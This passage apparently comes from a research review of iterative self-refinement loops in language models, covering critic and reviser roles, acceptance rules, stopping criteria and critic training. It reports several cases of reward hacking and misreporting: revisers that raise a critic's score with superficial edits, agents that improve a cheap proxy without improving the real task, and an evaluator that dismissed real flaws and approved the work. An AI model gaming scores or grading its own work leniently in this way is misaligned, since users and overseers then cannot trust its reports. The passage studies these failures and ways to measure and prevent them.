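*Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving the purpose behind it. It is a familiar problem in training, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can also happen during a single run of a loop, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

Pan and colleagues took 23 personal essays written by people for college applications and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 act as both critic and reviser for five rounds. The critic scored each version from 1 to 10, overall and for grammar, depth, detail and style. They also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see, which produced 92 sequences of drafts per model. Three human raters scored every version by the same criteria, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence.

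With GPT-3.5, the critic's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that read one essay at a time stayed close to the human raters. The gap appeared only when the judge took part in the loop, so the model's general ability to judge essays doesn't explain it. The gap was clear when the critic and reviser saw the same number of earlier rounds, and wider when both saw three rounds instead of one. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds.

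Pan and colleagues suggest that two roles that share a model and a history make the same mistakes about what the criteria mean. Grammar was the only criterion on which the critic's and the human raters' scores both kept rising. On the others, the human scores levelled off after one round or eventually fell.

One sample run shows how a reviser can satisfy a critic with a small addition. An essay about leading a school speaking team ended with an offhand remark that the team had finished in the top three. The critic asked for deeper reflection, so the reviser added two sentences about trust, motivation and collaboration after the remark. The depth score rose from 7 to 9, although the rest of the essay had changed little. In the next round, the reviser returned the same text, and the critic lowered the detail score from 9 to 7.

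The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may be less prone to this problem, but more recent loops still produce gains that are hard to interpret. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI reviewer guided the revision of 30 scientific papers, and its average score for them rose from 5.37 to 6.53. The second figure counts each paper's best revision, so random variation in the scores would have produced some of the rise. The scores improved much less without the reviewer's feedback, which may have improved the papers or shown the reviser what this reviewer rewards.

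Revisions don't always raise the critic's score. *Review Arcade* (2026) put papers through ten rounds of AI review and editing, after which 36% scored higher, 42% the same and 22% lower. It leaves open whether the gains reflected better science.

Reward hacking doesn't require an AI critic either. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, tested agents that repeatedly optimised code against a measure of performance that took little compute. The measure improved but performance on the real task did not in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts at a set of algorithm problems.

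### Better prose with the same errors

Xu and colleagues describe a translation that GPT-4 polished without fixing its errors. In the Yoruba original, a speaker says that his four-month-old mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation said that four healthy rats had developed diabetes. Two revisions later, it read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The score GPT-4 gave the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both times. Across all the Yoruba translations, an automatic measure of fluency rose over the rounds for all three models that Xu and colleagues checked.

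*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this pattern with newer models on translations of fiction. Professional translators assessed more than a million words in seven language pairs. The table shows how the scores they gave changed when a model listed the errors in its own translation and then revised it. The overall score is not an average of the other three.

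| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.4 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | +3.3 | −1.5 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +5.0 |

Every model's translations improved overall, so the polish helped readers, but accuracy fell slightly for three of the four. A plain request for a better translation, with no list of errors, produced larger overall gains for all four and the same mixed results on accuracy.

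The revisions did better in a smaller blind test. Translators compared passages from DeepSeek-V3's first translation and its fourth revision, shown in random order. They preferred the revision's fluency in 76.5% of comparisons and the first translation's in 2.0%. On accuracy, they preferred the revision in 50.0% and the first translation in 15.7%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the revision won on accuracy in 37 of 40 comparisons in Spanish but only 14 of 27 in German.

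Tan and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3 was no more likely to revise its low-confidence words than its high-confidence ones. It seemed to rewrite the text toward its own style instead of looking for errors. This fits another of their results, in which a weak reviser lowered the automatic score of a strong translation from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round, while a strong reviser raised that of a weak one from 64.8 to 83.1.

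Models may leave errors in place because they don't know what is wrong. On *RefineBench* (2025), which grades answers against checklists, Llama-3.1-70B's score went from 4.7 to 4.6 over five drafts when it had to find the faults itself. It scored about 44 points higher when it could read the checklist.

AI reviewers can also mistake better presentation for better content. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that changes to presentation alone raised AI reviewers' scores for scientific papers by 1.21 points on average.

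### The Mirror Loop and the amount of change

A developer without a trustworthy score might watch how much the text changes instead. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) measured these changes as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash revised answers to arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks, in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. The main measure was normalised edit distance, the amount of editing needed to turn one draft into the next, adjusted for length. It is 0 if the drafts are identical.

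Without outside information, average change fell 55%, from 0.193 in rounds 1 and 2 to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. It fell 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. In half the sequences, the model received one external check, such as a calculation or a confirmed fact, in round 3. Change in those sequences rose from 0.148 in round 2 to 0.190 in round 4, an increase of 28%.

DeVilling's experiment doesn't establish its conclusion that models can't make progress by reflecting on their own text alone. A loop that has found the right answer should also stop changing it. The models also had instructions not to add new information, which would itself limit change. An external check gave them new material to work in, so the text would probably have changed more afterward even if the check wasn't useful. DeVilling reports that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly,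 which would be better evidence, but gives no figures. All three models tested were small ones from 2024.

Two newer studies show that the amount of change is a poor guide to quality. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, and about 30% of the distinct words were new each time. In the last round, its output described a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly swapped words such as "Innovative" for "Pioneering" and kept the same eight sections. By contrast, in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine learning papers until they almost stopped changing, and a Gemini judge preferred the final versions to the originals.

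### What a sound test needs

Someone other than the critic has to judge whether a loop improves the work, and the right judge depends on the suspected problem. A fresh copy of the critic that hasn't seen the earlier rounds avoids the effect of shared history that Pan and colleagues found, but it may still favour its own style. A different model reduces that risk, but it may still overrate polished work. Human experts or reference answers protect best against polished errors, particularly if accuracy has its own score, as in Tan and colleagues' study.

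A judge that agrees fairly well with people overall may still be poor at choosing between versions of the same work. Kim cites a 2026 study by Landesberg in which a judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with true quality. When the judge had to pick the best of several answers, it captured only 21% of the possible improvement. This is a reason to be cautious about any result that depends on a single AI judge, such as Ueda and colleagues' tournament of research ideas.

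The judge should compare the final version with the first draft, in random order and without knowing which is which. Approving each edit separately isn't enough, because a series of acceptable edits can still spoil a document. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), heavy insertions made people like documents less even when the insertions were correct. The researchers should also choose in advance which round to test, because reporting whichever round scored best will overstate the gain.

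A fair test also needs a baseline that uses the same amount of computing as the loop. For five rounds, that is roughly the best of 11 independent drafts. The judge that picks the best draft shouldn't also supply the final score. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B gradually became less accurate as it refined its answers, while a majority vote over independent answers became more accurate as more answers were included.

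Finally, the test needs enough separate tasks. If judges compare n pairs of drafts, the margin of error on the share of wins is roughly 1/√n. With 50 pairs that is 14 percentage points either way, so revised drafts that win 60% of the comparisons might be no better than the first drafts. With 400 pairs the margin is 5 points. Several rounds on the same proposal don't count as separate tasks, because they share a starting point. Small samples can mislead, as in *AGENTIDEABENCH*, where the full run reversed the pilot's result.

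## Outside evidence, acceptance rules and stopping

A loop can compare each new draft with the old one, so that a bad revision doesn't become the starting point for the next round. Developers can make this and several other changes without modifying the models. Most of the changes counter one of the premises of the argument for drift: that the critic leans toward caution, that the reviser adopts advice without testing it, or that nothing restores what an earlier round removed.

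### External checks

Tests, calculations, searches and experiments make the second premise false, because they let the agents check whether a criticism is right before acting on it. They can also weaken the first premise, since a failed test points to a real fault and the critic has to guess less.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) compares methods for translating ordinary statements into a formal language so that a program called a prover can check the logic. On three of four problem sets, the prover accepted significantly fewer translations from Self-Refine, which did not receive the prover's feedback, than from Reflexion, a similar loop that received it. The paper's own loop, which also used the prover, did better than writing ten drafts and choosing among them. On the fourth set, every method scored close to the maximum.

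A loop that uses the prover's feedback can optimize for acceptance, so acceptance rates could exaggerate its advantage. But the paper also measured whether translations kept the original meaning. On this measure, the paper's own loop scored highest on two of the three harder sets and about the same as the others on the third.

In a March 2026 post, an engineer at Anthropic describes a system that builds applications over several hours. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the software, and an evaluator clicks through the running application before grading it. The engineer asked this system and a single Claude Opus 4.5 agent to build a tool for making video games. Only the full system's game responded to the controls, though the planner may account for some of that difference. The full system cost more than 20 times as much.

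The evaluator was lenient at first, even though it could use the application. It found real problems, then argued that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs and rewriting its instructions before its grades seemed reasonable. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was still much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. In a later project, the evaluator could test a music program's controls but couldn't hear the music, so its feedback on musical taste was less useful.

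External checks are harder to arrange for research proposals. Carrying out an idea in full, as the researchers in Si and colleagues' study did, takes far too long for one round of a loop, but a smaller check can sometimes settle an objection. For the harbour proposal, an agent could compare the frequencies of the dredgers' noise with those of the shrimp's crackle to see whether a filter could separate them. The result would show whether the reviser needed to delete the weeks after dredging, but not whether the proposal was original.

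### Keeping the best version

An *acceptance rule* breaks the third premise by keeping a revision only if it beats the version it would replace. Let y* be the best draft so far, y′ the new revision and J the judge's score:

- If J(y′) > J(y*), the revision becomes the new y*.
- Otherwise y* stays, and the next round starts from it again.

If the judge always ranks drafts correctly, the quality of y* never falls, so the loop returns a draft at least as good as every draft it produced, including the first. It may still do worse than independent drafts made with the same amount of computing.

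A biased judge gives no such guarantee. Write the judge's score as J(y) = q(y) + e(y), where q is the true quality and e is the judge's error. The rule accepts a revision whenever the change in q plus the change in e is positive, so a revision that lowers quality by one point passes if it raises the error by more than one. If the judge overrates safe drafts, the rule can accept a safer draft and then reject any revision that restores the bolder one. Xu and colleagues tested translation models that used such a rule and scored their own translations. The models' scores rose while the human scores barely changed.

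For tasks with right answers, we can add the judge to the accuracy recursion. Let f be the share of successful corrections that the judge accepts and g the share of false reversals that it accepts. The fixed point becomes

A* = f · CS / (f · CS + g · (1 − CL))

The table uses the earlier example, in which a round keeps 90% of right answers and fixes 30% of wrong ones. All figures are percentages.

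| Judge | Corrections accepted | False reversals accepted | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceptance rule | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fairly accurate | 90 | 20 | 93 |
| Accepts half at random | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Prefers wrong answers | 50 | 90 | 63 |

A judge that accepts changes at random slows the loop without changing where it ends up. A judge that prefers wrong answers does more harm than having no acceptance rule.

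Several recent systems base their acceptance rules on outside evidence. *HERO* (2026) describes a method for generating programs in which a revised program first has to pass the available automatic checks. A language model then decides whether the evidence supports the changes, so some of the model's bias can still enter at this step.

*ReForge* (2026) applies a stricter rule to algorithms that choose the picture quality of streamed video. On each earlier network, a revision can perform no more than a small tolerance, ε, below the best result so far. Comparing it with the best result prevents small losses from adding up. If the rule compared each revision only with the one before, five revisions could each lose almost ε, or nearly 5ε in total.

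*ReForge* tests a revision on the same 16 recorded sessions used to produce it, and the model receives the scores of its earlier attempts. Later revisions can therefore fit those sessions without working better on the network generally. Only a test on separate sessions, kept out of the loop, can show whether the improvement is real.

An acceptance rule can also provide feedback for the critic. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), the critic is told which of its past suggestions led to an accepted revision and is instructed not to repeat the others. This should help stop the critic from raising the same mistaken objection every round until the reviser gives in.

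### The same five critiques with and without a rule

The table applies five critiques to the harbour proposal, whose first draft scores 6.0 out of 10 for quality. The numbers are invented, and a revision's effect on quality does not depend on which draft it starts from. The accurate judge accepts a revision only if quality rises. The cautious judge considers only the risk of failure, and accepts every revision because each one lowers it.

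| Critique | Revision | Change in quality | No rule | Accurate judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The microphones changed after five years | Calibrate the two sets | +0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Dredging contaminates the recordings | Delete the weeks after dredging | −1.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Nothing tests the oxygen estimates | Reserve two years of data for a test | +0.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
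| A public forecast may fail | Correlate past data instead | −0.8 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| The shrimp may be responding to temperature | Stop studying the shrimp | −1.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

With no acceptance rule, the final draft is much worse than the first. Choosing the best draft at the end would give 6.5, because the loop had already deleted the weeks after dredging when it made the useful third revision. The accurate judge gets 6.9 by applying that revision to the best version so far. The cautious judge accepts every revision, so its result is the same as with no rule.

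An acceptance rule can reject a bad repair, but the reviser has to find a better one. The accurate judge prevents the fifth revision from removing the shrimp without answering the objection about temperature. A second attempt at the revision might answer it by using the weeks still in the draft.

A strict acceptance rule can also block a change that needs several rounds before it improves the result. When the Anthropic engineer asked for a museum website, the ninth version was polished but predictable. In the tenth round, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery. The generator had instructions to refine a design if its scores were improving and otherwise to try a different style. A strict rule would have rejected the gallery if its first version had scored below the polished page. A loop could avoid this by developing a radical alternative separately for a few rounds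 before comparing it with the current version, though this would take more model calls.

### When to edit and when to stop

Stopping early gives the loop fewer rounds in which to do damage, but all three premises still hold. It helps less if most of the damage happens in the first rounds.

Stopping early also gives up later improvements. The Anthropic engineer ran 5 to 15 rounds per website and found that later versions were generally better, though a middle version was sometimes better than the last. Saving every version and comparing them at the end takes little work and makes the choice of stopping point less important.

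An external check gives a loop a clearer reason to stop than the critic's opinion does. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) generates realistic workplace emails and questions about them. In most stages, a model revises the material only if a separate validator finds a fault, and revision stops when the material passes or the limit on attempts is reached. This protects sound drafts from unneeded repairs, as long as the validator is reliable.

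When no such check exists, a loop may have to rely on indirect signs that it has finished. The system in *AstroReview* (2025), which reviews and revises telescope proposals, stops when the text is nearly the same as in the previous round (cosine similarity above 0.90) and the reviewer's score has settled. Either sign could appear by chance, or because the reviser made only superficial edits. Even together, they can't distinguish a good proposal from a bland one that has stopped changing.

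*Procedura* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses more concrete conditions. The system turns a text prompt into a 3D model by writing a program for each part. A critic compares pictures of the model with a reference image and lists faults as high, medium or low priority. The loop can finish successfully only if the critic reports no high-priority fault and a geometric check finds no visible part disconnected from the rest. It can also stop without success if several edits fail to shorten the list of faults.

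Procedura also controls when the reviser may edit. Each diagnosis permits exactly one edit, and the critic needs up-to-date pictures before it makes another diagnosis. Without these rules, one version of the system made 15 edits after 2 diagnoses, so most of the edits relied on an outdated review. With them, it made about one edit per diagnosis. But the rules don't require the reviser to question the advice or compare the new result with the old one, so a conservative critic could still cause drift.

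Removing the entire refinement loop lowered an AI judge's average score on 36 complex objects from 0.828 to 0.800. This suggests the loop helps, but Lin and colleagues didn't measure how much the gate contributes. Allowing only one edit per diagnosis makes progress slow. On one model of a buggy, high-priority faults fell from four to two over three diagnoses before the system reached its edit limit.

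Mo and colleagues used a gate to prevent unneeded repairs, but it did not improve their results. The gate relied on the critic's own rating, whereas Procedura's check for floating parts uses measurements.

A loop also needs a rule for work that still fails when its attempts run out. *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes mathematical conjectures, precise statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The system freezes each version of a research direction before two critics review it, so an approval applies only to the exact version they read. In one experiment, each direction was allowed up to four repairs and three replacements. If nothing passed, the system followed the rule that "budget exhaustion never weakens the acceptance gate" and abandoned the direction.

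This rule prevents a weak draft from passing just because the system has spent a lot of effort on it, but it may leave the user with fewer results. Procedura does the opposite while building its first draft. It normally keeps a part that fails its quality checks three times and adds a warning, because the refinement loop may still fix the part. Keeping a failed part is reasonable in an intermediate draft but riskier in a final one.

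### Letting the reviser decline advice

The second premise fails if the reviser may reject advice and can tell good advice from bad. At the least, the instructions shouldn't require it to make a change. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) tested this on 164 short programming tasks. One model call wrote each program and a second reviewed it. In two versions, a gate first decided whether the program needed the second call.

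| Method | Programs correct (%) |
|---|---|
| First draft only | 95.1 |
| No gate, second call must rewrite | 66.5 |
| No gate, second call may leave the code alone | 96.3 |
| Gate, second call has a conservative prompt | 95.1 |
| Gate, second call must rewrite | 94.5 |

Removing the instruction to rewrite prevented nearly all the damage. The difference between 95.1% and 96.3% is only two programs, which is weak evidence that the second call improved on the first draft. With the conservative prompt, the gate sent only one program to the second call and blocked the fixes to both of those programs.

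*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gives a formula for what a gate adds. For N tasks, compared with always revising,

gain in accuracy = (false reversals blocked − successful corrections blocked) / N

Here the gate blocked two corrections and no false reversals on balance, so it lowered accuracy by 2/164, or 1.2 percentage points. A gate that decides before revision can at least avoid the second call, while a rule that compares the two versions afterwards needs both calls.

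For research proposals, a rule could require the reviser to answer each comment by accepting it, rejecting it or proposing a different repair, and to give a reason each time. In the harbour example, the reviser could accept that dredging affects the recordings but refuse to delete the weeks that separate the effects of oxygen and temperature. Requiring a reason isn't enough, because a model can write a plausible justification for whichever response it chooses. Bui's Thinking-in-Bets reduces this risk by recording the evidence before the criticism arrives, but it also made some revisers reject good advice.

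### Criteria that reject ordinary work

To counter the first premise, the critic must be able to send work back for being too ordinary as well as too risky. The Anthropic engineer set up a critic like this for website designs after finding that, without special instructions, Claude tended to produce "safe, predictable layouts". The evaluator graded design quality, originality, technical craft and usability, giving more weight to the first two. The engineer also instructed it to penalise common signs of AI design, such as purple gradients over white cards.

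The generator received the same criteria. Even its first designs were noticeably better than those made without them, so part of the benefit came before any critique. Unexpectedly, the criteria's statement that the best designs are "museum quality" made the designs more alike, so a criterion meant to discourage ordinary work can create a new common style. These are one engineer's observations, and nobody tested the criteria separately from the rest of the system.

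In MECA, one critic looks for mathematical errors and another rejects conjectures that only repackage known results. A final reviewer also rejects conjectures that are either routine or too broad to make progress on. This reviewer sees the conjecture and its sources but not the earlier discussion, so a persuasive argument from a previous round can't influence it.

Long and colleagues compared MECA with a simpler loop that wrote a draft and put it through five rounds of audit and revision. Both systems received older papers and tried to predict the main result of a later one. Over 20 target papers, MECA's best conjecture averaged 69.0 out of 100 for how closely it matched the result, compared with 48.0 for the simpler loop. The two systems differ in many ways, so the two-sided criterion may explain only part of the gain. The score also measures agreement with a published result rather than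 originality.

Rejecting an idea as ordinary gives the reviser little help in finding a better one. *SciAtlas* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a searchable map of more than 43 million papers. The system identifies an unsolved problem in a field, then searches that field and more distant ones for mechanisms that might solve it. In one case, it connected a problem in training AI agents with preconditioning, a technique it found in control theory. Feedback on creativity and feasibility then helped turn this connection into a specific method with planned tests. A critic could use the same kind of search to suggest a mechanism from a more distant field when an idea is too ordinary.

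On a benchmark of scientific ideas scored by language models, SciAtlas averaged 7.38 and the strongest alternative 7.12. SciAtlas also ranked first for originality and feasibility. This comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Qiao and colleagues also revised ideas on 50 AI topics using feedback from SciAtlas or other reviewing systems. The ideas revised with SciAtlas feedback ranked first on every criterion, but their lead was smaller in novelty than in clarity, effectiveness and feasibility. Knowing the literature better may therefore help a critic make an idea workable more than it helps make the idea original.

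### Independent drafts

Writing several drafts before any critique works against the third premise, because damage to one draft leaves the others intact. It also gives the critic alternatives to compare, but it requires more model calls at the start and a judge to choose among the results. In Mo and colleagues' experiment, the best of three ordinary attempts outscored the refinement loop, although the same critics chose the winner and supplied the score.

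Independent drafts are less useful if they all contain the same idea. Long and colleagues found that separate attempts at a broad topic often differed only on the surface. MECA therefore plans its research directions together, giving each a different starting point in the literature, a different kind of novelty to aim for and a list of overlaps to avoid. An agent then develops each direction separately and can't switch to another that looks easier. If the critics reject a conjecture, its replacement has to follow the same plan.

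This should prevent several difficult directions from turning into one easy one. But the shared plan means the drafts aren't fully independent, so a planner biased toward conventional directions could narrow the whole set. Long and colleagues didn't test the planning step separately.

### When no reliable check of originality exists

Acceptance rules, two-sided criteria and choosing among independent drafts all require someone to judge originality. Neither Li and colleagues' experts nor the first critic in *AGENTIDEABENCH* could do this reliably.

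A simple calculation shows how accurate the judge would have to be. Suppose each revision raises or lowers originality by one point, a share h of revisions lower it, and the judge recognises the direction of change with probability p. With an acceptance rule, the average change per round is

(1 − h) · p − h · (1 − p) = p − h

If 80% of revisions lower originality and the judge is right 60% of the time, originality falls by 0.2 points per round, compared with 0.6 without the rule. To stop the drift, the judge would have to be right at least 80% of the time, so a loop with a more conservative critic needs a more accurate judge.

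Without such a judge, it may be easier to check whether a draft has kept its distinctive part than to score its originality. Procedura's reviewer can add or clarify parts in the plan for a 3D model but can't remove or merge any, and software enforces this rule rather than the prompt. MECA similarly fixes the central subject of a conjecture and lists the simplifications that would remove its difficulty.

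A user could protect the harbour proposal in the same way by requiring every draft to keep the shrimp and the weeks after dredging. Mo and colleagues tried a softer version by telling their critic not to weaken an idea's core, but originality still fell with the stronger models. Software can confirm that a named part of a 3D model is still present, but checking whether a proposal still makes real use of the dredging weeks takes judgement.

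Protecting part of an idea can also preserve a mistake. If the dredging crew had switched off the microphones, the protected weeks would contain no usable data, but the loop would still have to keep them. So the user needs a way to lift the protection when new evidence shows that the idea can't work.

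## Training critics and revisers for the loop

Acceptance rules and stopping conditions limit the harm that a poor critic or reviser can do, while training is meant to make the critic and reviser better. A critique can read well and still leave the work no better, so the obvious first step, training a critic to write better critiques, may not improve the work.

### Why a good critique may not help

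Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, showed this on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing requests. In five comparisons, they replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the draft and reviser the same. In four others, they replaced a small reviser with a larger one and kept the draft and critique the same. An LLM judge rated each critique on its own, then how fully the revision carried it out. The table gives the range of changes in these ratings on a 10-point scale.

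| Larger model used as | Quality of the critique | How fully the reviser followed it | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Reviser | same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote critiques that looked better, but the revisions improved only slightly. For a story about martial arts, the smaller critic asked for a rival and a bigger part for the mentor, and the reviser made most of these changes. The larger critic asked for a redesign that tied together the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the reviser took only a few isolated suggestions from it. The reviser scored 3.50 for following the larger critic and 8.75 for following the smaller one. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues chose this example to illustrate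 the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

A reviser like this one is more likely to act on advice that is easy to follow. If safe repairs are usually the easy ones, as in the harbour proposal, a loop could drift toward caution even when its critic suggests bold and safe repairs equally often.

### Critics trained only on the final result

A critic can be trained by rewarding it when the revised answer is right, rather than by judging the critique itself. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to code, where a sandbox runs the revised program. To examine what a critic learns from such rewards, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained a small Qwen2.5 critic on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while keeping the reviser fixed.

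They tried three rewards. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the probability of error above which the critic gets a higher expected reward by having an answer changed than by leaving it alone. The calculation assumes that a change always fixes a wrong answer and always breaks a right one.

| Reward based on | Right answer kept | Right answer broken | Wrong answer fixed | Wrong answer left | Change pays above |
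|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Difference between the two answers | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Mainly corrections | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17% |

With the first two rewards, false reversals fell but corrections hardly rose, because the critic learned to discourage changes. Xi and colleagues call this critic "conservative". The two rewards probably had similar effects because they differ only by a constant for any given draft. The third reward produced more corrections but didn't effectively reduce false reversals.

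Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at recognising either right drafts or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic is rewarded only for correctly judging whether the draft is right. In the second, it is also rewarded when the revised answer is right, while a penalty keeps it close to the critic from the first stage.

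The table shows the percent correct with Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column is for the strongest critic trained only on the reviser's results. That critic used the method from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*.

| Problems | No critic | Trained on results only | Trained in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 45.7 | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| School maths | 75.7 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
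| Multiple-choice algebra | 63.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 |

On competition maths, the two-stage critic judged 85% of drafts correctly, compared with 71% for the other critic. Xi and colleagues also report that drafting, critiquing and revising used computing power more efficiently than generating three times as many independent answers, when both methods chose the final answer by majority vote. That comparison doesn't count the computing power used for training.

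### Rewarding the change from one answer to the next

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the reviser instead of the critic. The model answers a science question, reads a stock comment and answers again. The comment may challenge the answer, ask for a check or express approval, but it gives no information about the right answer. Because the type of comment is random, the model can't succeed by changing its answer whenever it is challenged.

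The reward depends on both answers:

- Wrong, then right: +1.0
- Right both times: +0.6
- Wrong both times: −0.1
- Right, then wrong: −1.0

Changing a right answer to a wrong one therefore loses 1.6 points compared with keeping it, while correcting a wrong answer gains 1.1 points compared with leaving it. By the same calculation as before, a change gains points on average only if the first answer has at least a 59% chance of being wrong.

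A model could exploit these rewards, since it gets a higher reward for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. The training reduces this risk by mainly adjusting the second answer. First answers became 0.4 to 3 points less accurate for the smaller of the two models tested, but not for the larger one.

After the comment, the trained 4B model averaged 51.5% accuracy on three sets of questions in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science, compared with 38.2% for the untrained 4B model. The trained 9B model averaged 55.6%, compared with 45.4% for the untrained one. The next table shows what each part of the method added for the 9B model. All figures are percentages of questions, and the last column is calculated from the others using the accuracy recursion.

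| Version | First answer right | Fixed | Broken | Second answer right | Fixed point (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 46 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 44.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 45.0 | 46 |
| Reward for the change | 45.9 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 50.1 | 66 |
| Adjusted weights for the four outcomes | 46.1 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 51.2 | 74 |
| More weight on the second answer | 46.6 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 53.0 | 81 |
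| Extra model chooses the final answer | 46.6 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.6 | 72 |

Rewarding only the final answer increased corrections and false reversals about equally, so accuracy barely moved. Rewarding the change led to more corrections than false reversals, with a ratio of about five to one by the fifth row. The fixed points are calculated as if these rates would hold over many rounds, which is unlikely.

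The extra model in the last row reads the question and the candidate answers and selects one. It added 2.6 points but nearly tripled the number of right answers changed to wrong ones. The calculation suggests that a loop using it every round would have lower long-run accuracy than a loop without it. The complete system changed more right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did in all six combinations of model and test. On the biomedical questions, the 4B model replaced about 29% of its right first answers with wrong ones.

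In earlier experiments, training a model only to resist pressure could make it worse at using good evidence. ReCrit avoids part of that trade-off by also rewarding successful corrections. But the model was responding to a stock comment that contained no evidence, so the results show how well it rechecks its own work, not whether it can tell a valid objection from a detailed but mistaken one.

### Training both roles on tasks with right answers

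A critic can also learn alongside the reviser that will use its advice. In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) trained a critic and a reviser to answer questions together over five rounds. To create training examples, they had the model respond normally, then prompted it toward the right answer and toward a wrong one. They continued each conversation several times to estimate how often it would end with the right answer. If prompting changed this estimate enough, they kept the better and worse responses as a training pair. They trained the critic on these pairs first, then the reviser.

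Estornell and colleagues tested three small models on five sets of questions. The trained pair was more accurate than a debate between untrained copies in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Gemma-2 on the MMLU exam questions, where the trained pair scored 51.0% and the debate scored 57.8%. Repeating the training lowered accuracy in six combinations, in some cases only slightly, so they use separate questions to decide whether another training pass is worthwhile.

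Estornell and colleagues found that untrained critics mostly agreed with the reviser, even when it was wrong. The critics' prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked for details the answer had missed, not for errors. Training made the critics more willing to disagree. Training only one of the two agents also helped. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Llama-3's accuracy was 81.1% with neither agent trained, 83.4% with only the critic trained, 86.7% with only the reviser trained and 88.7% with both trained.

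Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to play all three roles in building interactive web pages. Their system, WebLoop, runs each page in a browser and tests whether its functions work. The generator and reviser earn rewards from these tests. The critic sees only the requirements and the code, and its reward has two parts:

- D = (share of failed requirements it identifies) + (share of satisfied requirements it identifies) − 1
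- H = (average score of three revisions that use the critique) − (score of the draft)

D is a form of balanced accuracy, rescaled so that a critic that calls everything broken scores 0. The critic trains on D alone for 15 updates and then on H + 0.2 · D. This order follows *Critique-RL*, and it again worked better than rewarding only the result. Training the critic on H alone led to final scores of 38.0 on the WebRise benchmark and 34.6 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 41.5 and 38.9 for the full method.

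| Version | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first draft | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Untrained, after one round | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| Trained to revise without a critique, after revision | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| WebLoop, first draft | 39.1 | 34.2 |
| WebLoop, after one round | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Compared with trained revision alone, adding critique raised scores by only 1.5 points on WebRise but by 12.2 points on WebGen-Bench. The first drafts also improved, which accounts for much of WebLoop's total gain.

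Meng and colleagues then saved the model at three points in training and tested every pairing of generator and critic from those versions. The earliest pair scored 38.4 on WebRise and the latest pair 41.5. Using a later version in either role raised the score, whichever version filled the other role. The critic's progress therefore didn't depend on having a reviser from the same point in training. The test can't separate the generator's effect from the reviser's, because the two always came from the same saved version.

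### Training both roles on open-ended writing

Open-ended writing has no answer key or browser test, so Kim, Khalifa and colleagues based their rewards on an LLM judge, gpt-oss-120B. The judge reads the request, the draft, the critique and the revision together, and scores four things:

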